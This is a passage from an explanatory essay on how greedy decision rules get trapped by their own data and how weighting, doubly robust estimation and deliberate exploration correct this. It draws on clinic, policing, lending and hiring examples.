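Like the lender, the clinic gets new results to correct an overestimated option but none to correct an underestimated one. The trap occurs when A's average is already so low that B's corrected average is still higher.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but will never sit on a cold one either. They suggest that people and organisations often seem to avoid risk and resist change because learners tend to repeat whatever has worked. Observers usually attribute this behaviour to character or culture.

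A greedy learner can appear to dislike risk even when it has no preference for safety. For example, one option might always pay 50 while another pays either 100 or nothing with equal probability, so both pay 50 on average. The learner tries each once. Half the time, the second option pays nothing and the learner drops it. Otherwise, the learner may keep choosing it until its average falls below 50. With even odds, this happens with probability 1, because the failures eventually outnumber the successes. The learner therefore always ends up with the steady option.

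Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to learners who keep using an option they think is worse, but less often. Suppose an option has a true success rate of 50%, and the learner tries it three more times if the first try succeeds but only once more if it fails. The learner's final estimate of the success rate averages 62.5% after a first success and 25% after a first failure. Since the two first results are equally likely, the overall average is about 44%. This is too low because a lucky start is diluted by more new data than an unlucky one.

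Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) study procedures that collect more data on options that have done well so far. In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, they prove that under natural conditions the observed average for each option is, in expectation, lower than its true value. Their example is a clinical trial that assigns more patients to treatments that show early promise. The observed averages would tend to underestimate every treatment, including the good ones.

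In the clinic's case, A's long-run recorded average would be about 68% across many repetitions, although its true rate is 80%. In most repetitions, the clinic keeps using A, and A's average approaches 80%. In most of the trapped repetitions, the average stays at 0%, usually based on a single patient. An auditor who sees only one clinic's records therefore can't correct A's average by adding a standard 12 points.

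Pooling raw counts from many independent sites removes the bias in simple cases. Suppose many hospitals each try a treatment that has a 50% success rate, and try it a second time only if the first try succeeds. The success rates recorded at individual hospitals average 37.5%. But each hospital records an average of 0.75 successes in 1.5 tries, so the pooled rate is 50%. This works because hospitals whose first try succeeded contribute more tries. Pooling would not help if all the hospitals used one shared record to decide when to stop.

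### Harm that doesn't appear in the first 20 uses

The system corrects its overestimate of an option only if the option's failures appear in the record. When failures are rare but serious, this can take a long time. Suppose an option does serious damage in 5% of uses. The chance that the first 20 uses show no damage is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. It takes 59 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Twenty uses without damage cannot rule out a rate as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. If the damage occurs in one use per thousand, a 95% chance of seeing a case requires almost 3,000 uses.

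Suppose a greedy rule counts each harmless use of such an option as +1 and each harmful one as −20. The option's true average is then −0.05, while the alternative reliably scores 0.5. Until the first harm, the dangerous option averages 1, so the rule keeps choosing it. If the first harm comes within the first 41 uses, the average falls below 0.5 and the rule switches. In about 12% of cases the first harm comes later, when there are enough good results to keep the average from falling below 0.5, and the rule keeps choosing the option until at least one more person is harmed.

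This correction depends on complete records. If only one harm in ten is recorded, and the other nine count as harmless uses, the option's recorded average tends towards 0.895 instead of −0.05. In most cases the rule will then keep the option indefinitely. For the recorded average to settle below 0.5, at least 48% of the harms must be recorded. If the share is lower, more data won't help, because the new records will miss the same share of harms.

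Rare harm can also make a greedy rule drop the safer option. Suppose one treatment harms one patient in 1,000 and another harms one in 100. If the first treatment harms its first patient, its average is −20, and the rule will never choose it again.

### Knowing an option's success rate may not be enough

Whether a greedy rule can get trapped depends on what its designers know about the options in advance. Slivkins and colleagues worked out the exact condition for problems with a finite number of possibilities. They call a worse option self-identifiable if knowing its true success rate would be enough to show that a better option exists. If every worse option has this property, a greedy rule eventually avoids them all. If even one doesn't, some starting data will give the rule a positive chance of staying with a worse option forever.

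Suppose the clinic has used B so often that it knows B's success rate is 50%. If it has no other information, A's rate could still be 80% or 30%. Slivkins and colleagues call the second possibility a decoy, meaning an alternative to the truth that agrees with it about B but makes B the best choice. Every result from B fits both possibilities equally well, so the clinic can't learn which is true by continuing to use B.

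Now suppose the clinic knows that the two success rates add up to 130%. Once it learns that B succeeds 50% of the time, it can infer that A succeeds 80% of the time and switch without another trial of A. A weaker fact would also be enough, such as a finding from a reliable outside study that at least one of the treatments works in 70% of patients. In both cases the clinic must use this knowledge in its estimates, and the knowledge must be correct, because the theorem assumes that the truth is among the possibilities the rule considers.

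The proof of the failure result follows the same steps as the two-trial trap. First, the starting data make the other options look as they would in the decoy world. Then the average of the chosen option stays close to its true value, so the rule never switches away from the decoy. Both events have a positive probability. The probability that the rule gets stuck this way can be very small, and the theorem guarantees only that it isn't zero.

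Trying one option often doesn't teach the system about others, even when they share features. Suppose a treatment plan has two on/off settings. The first adds 0.6 to a health score when on and subtracts 0.6 when off, and the second adds or subtracts 0.3 in the same way. The best plan has both on and scores 0.9. If the system settles on the plan with the first on and the second off, it sees a score of 0.3. It would see the same score if the first setting's effect were 0.2 and the second's were −0.1, in which case the current plan would be the best one. The system would have to change a setting to tell these two explanations apart.

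Slivkins and colleagues show that decoys of this kind exist for almost all problems in which the score is a sum of such effects, or in which designers know only that similar options have similar results. They also find that self-identifiability makes a problem easy for any reasonable learning rule, so a greedy rule's success on such a problem doesn't show that it is better than other rules.

### Where greedy rules do well

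Differences among cases can supply the variation that a greedy rule does not deliberately create. Suppose a lender uses one formula for all applicants that gives each feature a fixed weight. Even if the lender approves only people who look safe, those people will differ in income, age and debts, and their repayments can reveal the weight of each feature. The lender can then use those weights to assess people it has refused. Slivkins and colleagues prove that a greedy rule succeeds in problems of this type if the cases vary in every relevant direction for each option.

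The condition can easily go unmet in practice. If self-employment has its own weight in the formula and the lender never approves self-employed applicants, the lender cannot learn that weight from salaried borrowers, however varied they are. The result also depends on the simple formula. When the designers assume only that similar cases have similar outcomes, greedy rules fail for almost all problems, even with varied cases.

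Having many options can help too. An option that succeeds 80% of the time has a 20% chance of failing on its first try, but the chance that five such options all fail on their first try is 0.03%. A greedy rule may therefore drop several good options and still find another just as good. Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms*, call this free exploration. They find that it becomes important when the number of options is at least about the square root of the number of decisions, such as 100 options for 10,000 decisions. In their simulations, greedy rules did better than standard rules that deliberately test uncertain options, because the standard rules spent too many decisions on poor options.

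This argument holds only if a fair number of options are close to the best. Bayati and colleagues assume this by drawing success rates from a distribution with plenty of values near the top. If only one drug in a thousand works, the other 999 can't replace it.

The number of decisions also matters because the expected loss from the greedy rule grows with each patient, while the loss from a fixed number of extra trials does not. In the clinic example, the greedy rule has about a 15% chance of losing 0.3 successes per patient, an average loss of about 0.046. Suppose that trying each treatment five more times would remove this risk. The five extra uses of B would lose about 1.5 successes. With 10 patients, the greedy rule loses less than half a success on average, so the extra trials aren't worth it. With 1,000 patients, it loses about 46. The two losses are equal at roughly 32 patients.

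Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet (2021) argue in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* that many practical problems have enough options and a short enough horizon to favour the greedy rule. They accept that a rule with deliberate testing performs better in the long run, but note that it can take an extremely long time to overtake the greedy rule.

With few options, the trap can cause large losses quite early. Zhou and colleagues compared rules on 100 randomly generated problems with two options each. After 1,200 decisions, the plain greedy rule had lost 42.5 successes on average, while Thompson sampling, a standard rule that includes some deliberate testing, had lost 6.04. After 3,200 decisions, the greedy rule had lost 112 and Thompson sampling 7.92. The greedy rule's loss had grown almost exactly in proportion to the number of decisions, as expected if some runs were trapped.

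The greedy advantage in their title belongs to a modified rule. It adds imaginary trials to each option's record, so an option with S successes in N tries gets the score

(S + α) / (N + β),

where α is the number of imaginary successes and β the number of imaginary trials. Suppose the clinic sets both to 2. After A fails and B succeeds, A scores 2/3 and B scores 1. If B then has three successes in six tries altogether, its score is 5/8, which is lower than A's. The clinic therefore tries A again, whereas the plain greedy rule never would.

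Larger values of α and β make the trap much less likely but make the rule slower to drop options that really are poor. Zhou and colleagues calculate this trade-off and choose the values to suit the number of decisions. Across 24 test settings, their best practical version lost an average of 13.5% fewer successes than the strongest competing method in each setting. The tests used two or five options with fixed success rates and immediate results, so they don't show how the rule performs when harm is rare or arrives late.

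### Checking a real system

An auditor can start by looking at the record each dropped option had when the system dropped it. Suppose the system dropped an option after one success in four tries, while the option now in use succeeds 70% of the time. An equally good option would succeed at most once in four tries about 8% of the time. The real chance of dropping it is higher, because the rule could have done so after any try that left its average low. If the system dropped 30 options on records like this, some of them may well be as good as the current one.

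With an outside benchmark, exact knowledge of the current option's results can show that a better one exists. If a comparable hospital achieves 80% and the local system has settled on a treatment that achieves 50%, the difference is a reason to reconsider the abandoned treatments. Without a benchmark or a reliable link between the options, a long and stable record for the current option is not evidence that the others are worse.

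If the designers rely on varied cases, the auditor should check the variety among the cases in which the system chose the current option. Variety among all applicants is not enough, since the refused ones contribute no outcomes. If they rely on having many options, the auditor should ask how many are close substitutes for the best one. If they rely on a short horizon, the auditor should count how many future decisions will depend on the same records. Even if a model runs for only three months, an early mistake will last longer if the model's successors train on the data it collected.

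Success rates can also change, though the theorems above assume they are fixed. A treatment that failed two years ago may since have improved, but a greedy rule that dropped it will not collect the new data that would show this.

Designers can estimate the risk before release by simulating the rule several thousand times with plausible success rates and counting how often it ends on a worse option. The simulation should include the delays and missing reports they expect in practice. For each serious harm, they should also calculate how many uses it would take to have a 95% chance of recording at least one case. If a harm occurs in 5% of uses and half the cases are recorded, that takes 119 uses, by which time the system will have harmed about six people.

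## Correcting records for the system's own choices

A greedy rule can drop an option entirely, but many systems just choose some options much more often than others, which makes their records lopsided. An analyst can correct the records without collecting new data if the system recorded how likely it was to make each choice.

Suppose a police program sends one officer to area A or area B each day and picks A with probability 0.9. A visit to either area turns up an incident 10% of the time. After 1,000 days, the officer has visited A about 900 times and B about 100 times, and has recorded about 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. Anyone who used these counts to measure crime would think A had about nine times as much as B.

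### Dividing by the selection probability

The correction divides each area's incidents by that area's selection probability. This gives 90/0.9 = 100 for A and 10/0.1 = 100 for B.

To see why it works, take a single day and an area with selection probability p. Let y be 1 if a visit there would find an incident and 0 if it would not. With probability p, the officer goes there and the analyst enters y/p. Otherwise the analyst enters 0. The average entry is

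p · (y/p) + (1 − p) · 0 = y.

Over 1,000 days, the entries therefore add up, on average, to the number of incidents the officer would have found by visiting that area every day. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson, who published it in 1952 for surveys that sample some people more often than others. Machine learning researchers usually call it inverse-probability or inverse-propensity weighting.

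In this example, dividing incidents by visits would also show that the areas are alike, since both rates are 10%. That method fails when the selection probability changes with circumstances. Suppose half of the days are busy and half are quiet. In either area, incidents occur on 16% of visits on busy days and 4% on quiet days. The program picks A with probability 0.95 on busy days and 0.85 on quiet days.

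| Area and type of day | Visits | Incidents | Incidents divided by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, busy | 475 | 76 | 80 |
| A, quiet | 425 | 17 | 20 |
| B, busy | 25 | 4 | 80 |
| B, quiet | 75 | 3 | 20 |

A now has 93 incidents in 900 visits (10.3%) and B has 7 in 100 (7%), although the areas are still identical. The weighted totals are 100 each.

The same weights can estimate how a different decision rule would have performed. The analyst keeps the cases in which the new rule would have made the same choice as the old system, divides each outcome by its selection probability, and averages over all n cases:

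V = (1/n) · Σ (matchᵢ · rᵢ / pᵢ),

where matchᵢ is 1 if the choices agree and 0 if they don't, and rᵢ is the outcome. A rule that always visits B matches on 100 days, so its estimated rate is (10/0.1)/1,000, or 10%.

Developers can also use the weights in training, so that records of rare choices influence the model more. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) describes a method that reweights a recommender's training data each time it retrains, using selection probabilities that the system can calculate from its own history. In simulations, this method improved recommendations more than earlier correction methods did.

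### Discarding records instead

A department that buys a prediction program may have no way to give it weighted records. Ensign and colleagues therefore correct the input by deleting some incidents at random before the program trains. If the officer had a 90% chance of going to A, the department deletes each incident found there with probability 90% and each incident found in B with probability 10%. On average, this leaves 9 of the 90 incidents in A and 9 of the 10 in B.

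The two areas come out equal because a record is added only if the officer goes to the area and the record is then kept. The probabilities of these two events are 0.9 and 0.1 for A, and 0.1 and 0.9 for B, so the product is 0.09 for both. In the urn model, the department draws a second ball after each discovery and adds the new ball only if the two draws differ in colour.

With discarding, two areas with equal crime rates each supply half of the new records, whatever their patrol shares, so an early imbalance shrinks instead of persisting. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the second area supplies 52.4% of the new records, whatever its patrol share, and no longer takes over.

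Discarding records makes the estimate less precise. In the example, the department throws away 82 of its 100 incidents, and the ratio between the two areas then has a standard error of about 47%, compared with 33% under weighting, which uses every record.

Ensign and colleagues tested the correction on the Oakland data, applying it only to incidents that officers discovered. The urn appeared to converge to the right shares over 1,000 days in both pairings of regions, with and without reports from residents.

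The gradual loss of old balls in these simulations probably helped the correction, because almost none of the starting balls remained at the end. For the two regions that began with 609 and 7 balls, an urn without this decay would, on its average path, still send about 85% of patrols to the busier region after 1,000 days. It would change slowly because the department rarely visits the other region at first and discards nearly everything it finds in the busier one.

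In the 300 one-year simulations of PredPol, the corrected predictions fluctuated around the right shares, but Ensign and colleagues describe the process as still quite noisy. A real department gets only one run, so its patrols could be badly skewed for a while even though the method is right on average.

### What to log when the system decides

Both corrections depend on the selection probability, which is hard to reconstruct later but easy to save when the system makes the choice. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft system that chose articles for the MSN homepage. For each decision, the system logged the features, the chosen option and the probability of choosing it, and later added the outcome. It also saved which version of the model had made the choice, so that engineers could reproduce that choice.

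The researchers corrupted MSN's training data in ways they had seen in practice, then compared the performance they estimated in training with performance on later data. With correct records, the two agreed to within 5%. When the researchers replaced users' browsing history with default values in a fifth of the records, as can happen when another process updates the history after the decision, the two differed by a factor of 1.2. When they included the chosen option among the features, the two differed by a factor of 8.7.

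Outcomes that arrive at different speeds also cause errors. If quick clicks enter the data before slow ones, the system favours articles that people click on immediately. The MSN system therefore waited ten minutes for each outcome before using the record.

Human overrides are harder to handle. MSN's editors sometimes locked a story in place, and a typical system would log the editors' story with the probability of the algorithm's choice. Overriding 10% of the choices in this way produced a threefold discrepancy.

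In the police example, suppose that on 50 of the 100 days when the program picks B, a sergeant sends the officer to A instead. The log shows A as the area visited but keeps B's probability of 0.1. The officer finds five incidents on those days, and each counts ten times. A's estimate rises to 150 and B's falls to 50. The log should therefore contain both the program's choice and the final one. The analyst can then work out the true probabilities, 0.95 and 0.05, and recover 100 for each area if the sergeant overrides the program at random, but not if the sergeant acts on a tip that nobody wrote down.

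When nobody logged the probabilities, analysts often estimate them from the features. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, tested how much this estimation matters for rules that treat a fixed share of people, such as the customers most likely to respond to an offer. Weighting failed in 6.3% of the test settings with exact probabilities and in 37% to 63% with estimated ones. Li simulated the logging, so the size of the effect may differ in real systems.

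Developers of language-model products face the same problem. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) reconstructed the probability of each tool and style choice that a health coach had made in a 23-session pilot. It treated each turn separately and did not claim an unbiased estimate of a rule's long-term value.

Netflix avoids the reconstruction by choosing artwork and video previews at random for a small share of its traffic, using known probabilities that it logs exactly (Kong, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026, *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix*). It applies inverse-probability weighting to these records as its main test before a live trial. For video previews, the weighted estimates put two new models ahead of the old one by 0.33% and 0.38%, and a five-week live trial ranked the three models in the same order.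 The two new models differed by only 0.006 percentage points in that trial, so the agreement mainly shows that weighting correctly identified both as improvements.

### When one record counts a hundredfold

Weighting gives the right answer on average, but the estimate for a rarely chosen option can be far off in any one dataset. With n days, an incident rate λ and a selection probability p, its standard error is

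√( n · (λ/p − λ²) ).

In the original example, A's estimate of 100 has a standard error of 10, and B's has a standard error of 31. If the program picked B with probability 0.01, B's standard error would be 100, as large as the estimate. The officer would visit B about ten times in 1,000 days and find one incident on average, and each incident found would count as 100. There is a 37% chance the officer would find none, which would make the estimate zero.

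Analysts often summarise this loss of precision as an effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each record. In the example with busy and quiet days, the 100 visits to B have weights of 20 or 6.7, so they are worth about 75 equally weighted visits. The loss can be much larger. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) reports simulations with ten options in which the effective sample size for the worst-covered option fell from 1,062 to 222 and then to 40 as the minimum selection probability dropped from 5% to 1% to 0.1%.

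More randomness in the log doesn't always improve the estimates, because they depend on how often the old system chose the options that the new rule would choose. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which choosing uniformly at random produces very inaccurate estimates, since the rule under evaluation uses only the ten best options. A low effective sample size is a useful warning of this problem, but only if the probabilities are reliable. Li found that it could be misleading when the model of the probabilities was poor.

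### Capping the weights

Clipping sets a maximum weight. With a cap of 20, an incident in B at probability 0.01 counts 20 times instead of 100. This reduces the standard error of B's estimate from 100 to 20, but it also lowers the average estimate from the correct value of 100 to 20. The typical error, counting both bias and chance, falls only from 100 to about 82.

This bias always works against the options the system neglected, so clipping restores part of the distortion that weighting was meant to remove. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) warns that the cap is hard to tune and that a system trained on clipped records may copy the old system. In the police example, the bias can be temporary. If the program divides the next patrols in proportion to the average estimates, 100 and 20, B gets 17% of them. An incident in B then has a weight of 6, and the cap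 no longer affects it.

The exact cap may matter little within a reasonable range. In *Beyond IPS*, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) found nearly the same error with caps of 10, 20 and 100 in a simulated advertising system. They used the weights to train a model of people's responses, and such a model is less sensitive to a few extreme records than a direct weighted average.

### Adding a model of the outcome

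The analyst can also predict the outcomes that the system didn't observe. A model trained on past visits might estimate a daily incident rate for B, and the analyst would then apply that rate to all 1,000 days. This avoids large weights, but any error in the model carries over into the answer.

Doubly robust estimation combines the two methods. It starts with the model's prediction for every case, then uses the weighted records to correct the prediction. If q is the predicted outcome, the estimate for each case is

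q + (y − q)/p

when the system chose the option, and q when it didn't. Suppose the model predicts an 8% incident rate for B, so its total is 80. On the 100 visits to B it expected 8 incidents, but the officer found 10. Dividing the difference by 0.1 adds 20, which gives 100.

The method also tolerates a wrong probability if the model is right. Suppose the log gives B's probability as 0.2 instead of 0.1:

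| Estimate for B (correct answer: 100) | Logged probability 0.1 | Logged probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting alone | 100 | 50 |
| Model alone, predicting 8% | 80 | 80 |
| Doubly robust, predicting 8% | 100 | 90 |
| Doubly robust, predicting 10% | 100 | 100 |

Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) prove in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* that the remaining bias is the average product of the model's error and the probability error. Here the model is 20 too low and the probability error is 1 − 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, so the estimate is 10 too low. The estimate can still be badly wrong if both errors are large. In Li's tests, doubly robust estimates barely changed when estimated probabilities replaced exact ones.

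How much the method helps with large weights depends on how common the outcome is. A perfect model of B's 10% incident rate reduces the standard error only from 31 to 30, because the model can't predict which days will have incidents. For an outcome that happens 90% of the time, such as loan repayment, the same calculation gives a drop from 90 to 30.

Some versions leave out the weighted correction when the weight exceeds a threshold. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) chooses this threshold for each rule under evaluation to balance bias against variance. For cases above the threshold, the analyst relies entirely on the model, even though these cases have the fewest records to train it on.

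Malmir and colleagues at Meta tested these methods on the company's advertising system. Auctions, filters and business rules affect which ad a person sees, so the system has no selection probabilities to log. The researchers instead trained a classifier to tell which ranking rule had produced a given ad display, and used its output to estimate the weights, which they capped at 20. They compared the results with a live trial of the existing rule and five candidates.

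Estimates of the rules' click rates were off by an average of 4.1% with weighting alone, 12% to 14% with the outcome models, and about 2% with the doubly robust methods. Choosing the best rule was harder. Weighting alone led to the right choice in 24% of the subsamples, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Using a single outcome model raised this to between 36% and 40%, perhaps because the model's errors were similar for all the rules and partly cancelled out in the comparison. The rules were nearly tied, and Malmir and colleagues conclude that only a live trial could show which of the top two was better.

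### Errors that no weight can remove

Weighting corrects for differences in how often incidents are observed, but it doesn't correct errors in how they are recorded. If officers in B record only half of the incidents they find, B's records show 5 incidents and the corrected total is 50, compared with 100 for A. A doubly robust estimate has the same problem because its model is trained on the same records.

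Weighting also cannot recover an option that the system never chose, because there are no records to weight. This problem is easy to miss when a system decides by a fixed rule. A lender that approves everyone above a threshold has a selection probability of 1 for each approved applicant and 0 for everyone else, so every recorded outcome has a weight of 1 and the correction changes nothing. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) finds severe bias when analysts take methods that require randomized decisions and apply them to systems that decide without randomness.

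An outcome model can still estimate results for such cases, but only by extrapolating. Malmir and colleagues derive a limit on the resulting error. Suppose a new lending rule would give 15% of its loans to people the old rule always refused. Even with unlimited records of past loans, the new rule's estimated repayment rate could be off by up to 15 percentage points. They recommend a live trial when the share of such loans is too large for the decision at hand.

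## Testing options the system would otherwise avoid

A lender can't use weighting to learn about applicants it always refused. Lakkaraju and colleagues call this kind of partial feedback "selective labels" in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), because past decisions determine which outcomes, or labels, anyone sees. In their bail example, a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that defendant.

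Rejecting applicants can leave a very large gap in a lender's data. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 records from the US online lender LendingClub, which issued 53,367 loans and rejected 337,277 applications. Of the loans it issued, 8,644 defaulted. If LendingClub had approved everyone, the default rate could have been anywhere from 2%, if all the rejected applicants had repaid, to 89%, if none had. Narrowing this range without assuming that rejected applicants resemble accepted ones requires lending to a few of the rejected applicants or finding their outcomes elsewhere.

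### One uncertain treatment under five rules

Suppose a clinic has used treatment A 100 times with 60 successes, and treatment B 4 times with 2 successes. A greedy rule picks A because its success rate is higher, 0.6 compared with 0.5. Other rules also take into account how uncertain B's success rate is after only four uses, and they differ in how they respond to that uncertainty.

An optimistic rule adds a bonus for uncertainty to each average. The best-known version, the upper confidence bound or UCB, gives an option the score

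average + √(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of times the clinic has used that option and t is the number of trials of all options so far, here 104. The bonus is 0.30 for A and 1.52 for B. A pessimistic rule subtracts the same amount.

| Rule | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (average) | 0.60 | 0.50 | A |
| Pessimistic (average minus bonus) | 0.30 | −1.02 | A |
| Optimistic (average plus bonus) | 0.90 | 2.02 | B |
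| Random exploration in 10% of cases | 95% | 5% | Usually A |
| Thompson sampling | 68% | 32% | A about twice as often as B |

The first three rows show scores and the last two show selection probabilities. Only the ranking of the scores matters. B's score of 2.02 is not an estimate of its success rate, which can't exceed 1.

An option's bonus shrinks as the clinic tries it and grows slowly while the clinic doesn't, so no option stays out of use forever. In the two-trial trap described earlier, where the better treatment failed its first patient, the optimistic rule would have tried that treatment again by the seventh patient, even if the other treatment had succeeded every time.

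Random exploration is simpler. In this version, often called ε-greedy, the clinic picks between A and B by a fair coin toss in 10% of cases and follows the greedy rule in the rest. B therefore gets 5% of patients, even after it has failed 1,000 times, unless someone lowers the 10%.

Thompson sampling adjusts that share as results arrive. The clinic represents what it knows about each success rate as a probability distribution. If it starts by treating all rates as equally likely, its results give Beta(61, 41) for A and Beta(3, 3) for B. For each patient, the clinic draws one random value from each distribution and uses the treatment with the higher draw. B's distribution is wide, so its draw is higher about 32% of the time. This is also the probability that B is better, given the data and the starting assumption. If B then succeeded in 10 of 20 further trials while A's record stayed the same,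 B's share would fall to about 18%. William Thompson proposed this method in 1933 for choosing between treatments, and technology companies rediscovered it in the 2000s, according to *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026).

The two random methods also let the clinic log the probability of each selection for later weighting. Because the optimistic rule always makes the same choice from the same data, it doesn't provide these selection probabilities.

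Optimism is harder to apply when a system predicts outcomes from many features. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, Foster and Rakhlin (2023) show that it can fail outside simple model classes such as linear ones. They favour a randomised method called inverse gap weighting, which works with any prediction model. Uber, Adyen and Expedia have used it. With two options, a simple version chooses the one with the worse prediction with probability 1/(2 + γ·gap), where the gap is the difference between the two predictions and γ controls how much the system explores. If γ is 50, an option predicted to be 0.1 worse is chosen in 14% of cases, and one predicted to be 0.4 worse in 5%.

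### Why optimism can be dangerous

The optimistic rule chooses B because the clinic knows little about it. If B's average stayed at 0.5, the rule would give B to the next 54 patients before going back to A. If B's true success rate were only 20%, the rule would go back to A sooner, after about 19 more patients had received B. About 15 of those treatments would fail, compared with about eight if the same patients had received A.

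The formula does not account for how bad a failure is. A drug and a headline get the same bonus if they have had the same number of trials. If the clinic records only whether the illness improved, a side effect doesn't lower B's score. The rule will keep choosing B while the side effect is harming patients, for the same reason that it tries good options that would otherwise be overlooked.

The pessimistic rule has the opposite fault because it never tests B. This protects patients if B is dangerous but denies them a better treatment if B is better than A. Pessimism can still be the right choice when a single mistake would be irreversible and A is good enough. A designer can also combine the two approaches by ruling out options whose worst plausible harm is too great and exploring the rest.

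### What 80 loans can tell a lender

Suppose a lender refuses 4,000 applicants and then approves 2% of them, or 80, at random. If 12 of these borrowers default, the lender can estimate that 15% of refused applicants would default, with a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. Halving that margin takes four times as many loans, or 320, of which 48 would default at the same rate.

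Whether accuracy to within 8 points is enough depends on the decision. If the lender had expected 32 of these 80 applicants (40%) to default, 12 defaults would be enough to show that its estimate was much too high. But if it earns $100 on each repaid loan and loses $600 on each default, it breaks even at a default rate of 14.3%, and the test can't show whether the group's rate is above or below that. The test would cost the lender only $400 net, because the 68 repaid loans would earn $6,800 and the 12 defaults would lose $7,200.

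Simple random approval also gives few loans to small groups. If 5% of the refused applicants are self-employed, about four of the 80 loans will go to them. The lender can approve more people from groups it knows little about, as long as it records each person's chance of approval.

Monedo, a financial technology company that made small loans in Spain, ran a larger test of this kind. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) report in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that it approved 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally have refused. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those it had accepted normally. At the usual rate, about 530 fewer people would have fallen that far behind. Monedo had historically accepted 20–40% of applicants, so the figures imply that very roughly 73–84% of the borrowers it would have refused fell that far behind.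 A lender may find from such a test that most of its refusals were sound, even if it expected to discover many wrongly refused customers.

The random loans were still useful because Kozodoi and colleagues could use them to check methods that don't require random lending. They measured how well a scoring model separates good borrowers from bad ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Testing the model only on accepted applicants gave a figure that was off by about 0.12, and reweighting those applicants did no better. Another method was off by about 0.01. It filled in the refused applicants' missing outcomes at random, using their old risk scores as probabilities, and averaged the results over many repetitions.

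Guessing the missing outcomes helped less with training a new model than with testing one. The researchers' best method reduced the bad rate among the applicants a model would accept from 23.9% to 22.1%. They estimate that better training was worth about $3 per loan and better testing about $29, assuming an average loan of $375 and a loss of half the amount owed on each default. This suggests that a lender that can afford only a small random sample should keep it for testing. The results come from one lender, though, and several of the researchers worked there during the study.

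Exploration can cost little on average when the system already makes many decisions. In a simulation of debt collection, *JUBILEE* (2026) raised the share of random choices from zero to 8% for nine months. The collector's score fell by about 0.5%, or $1.41 to $1.66 per decision. These figures do not include any harm to the debtors.

### Exploring in hiring and medicine

Employers face the same problem when they choose whom to interview. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on their résumés alone. They compared the recruiters' choices with those of two algorithms. One picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired after an interview, and the other added a bonus that grew with the uncertainty of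 that prediction.

| Who selects | Interviewees hired | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Algorithm without exploration | 32% | 4.2% |
| Optimistic algorithm | 27% | 24.3% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. The optimistic algorithm chose more of them because the company had interviewed few people like them, so the algorithm's predictions about them were less certain. Li and colleagues report in their summary of the results that even with race, ethnicity and gender hidden from the algorithms, both the ordinary and the optimistic one selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did.

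In this comparison, the algorithm that explores would lead to an estimated five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the other algorithm. The company never used either one, so Li and colleagues estimated the hiring rates by weighting the results of people whom recruiters had interviewed. The algorithms could learn only from those people too. "Hired" also means that the applicant satisfied the company's interviewers, who may have been biased. The researchers had job ratings and promotion records for only a small subset of workers, and these gave some support to the algorithms' choices.

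In medicine, exploring algorithms are no longer confined to simulation. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) describes a trial in which an app learns which notifications help people with high blood pressure eat less salt. The paper names Thompson sampling as the most common method in digital trials of this kind. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) reports that a version of the method also ran in the Oralytics trial, which sent prompts to people at risk of dental disease. These conditions favour exploration because a useless notification does little damage and the app can soon detect whether the person brushed their teeth. The same method would need much tighter limits to choose drug doses.

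### Limiting what a test can do

Conservative bandits are rules for exploration that must keep total results above a fixed fraction of what the standard option would have achieved. Suppose the clinic requires 95% of the successes expected from always using A and, to be safe, counts every use of B as a failure until the results arrive. After 100 uses of A, it expects 60 successes. Five uses of B would raise the required total to 59.85, so the rule allows them, but a sixth would raise it to 60.4. As B's results come in, the clinic can count a cautious estimate of B's successes and test B more often.

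This limit protects the average outcome but not the five patients who receive B. If B seriously injured 5% of patients, there would still be a 77% chance that none of the five was injured, and the rule would then allow more uses. When serious harm is possible, a separate cap on exposure is therefore necessary. For example, a lender that issues at most 80 test loans of $500 each can't lose more than $40,000 in principal, whatever the default rate.

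Lending in batches can reduce the expected harm further. The lender might first issue 20 loans and stop if eight or more default. If the true default rate were 15%, it would stop by mistake less than 1% of the time. If the rate were 50%, it would stop 87% of the time and avoid about 30 further defaults. However, Monedo doesn't count a loan as bad until the borrower has been behind for three months, so four batches would take at least a year.

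Small experiments aren't always best for the lender. In a model of an online lender, *Optimal Information Acquisition Strategies* (2024) finds that a series of small experiments is optimal when the interest rate is fixed from outside, but the conclusion changes when the rate is determined within the model. This result concerns the lender's profit, and a lender might still prefer small experiments to protect borrowers.

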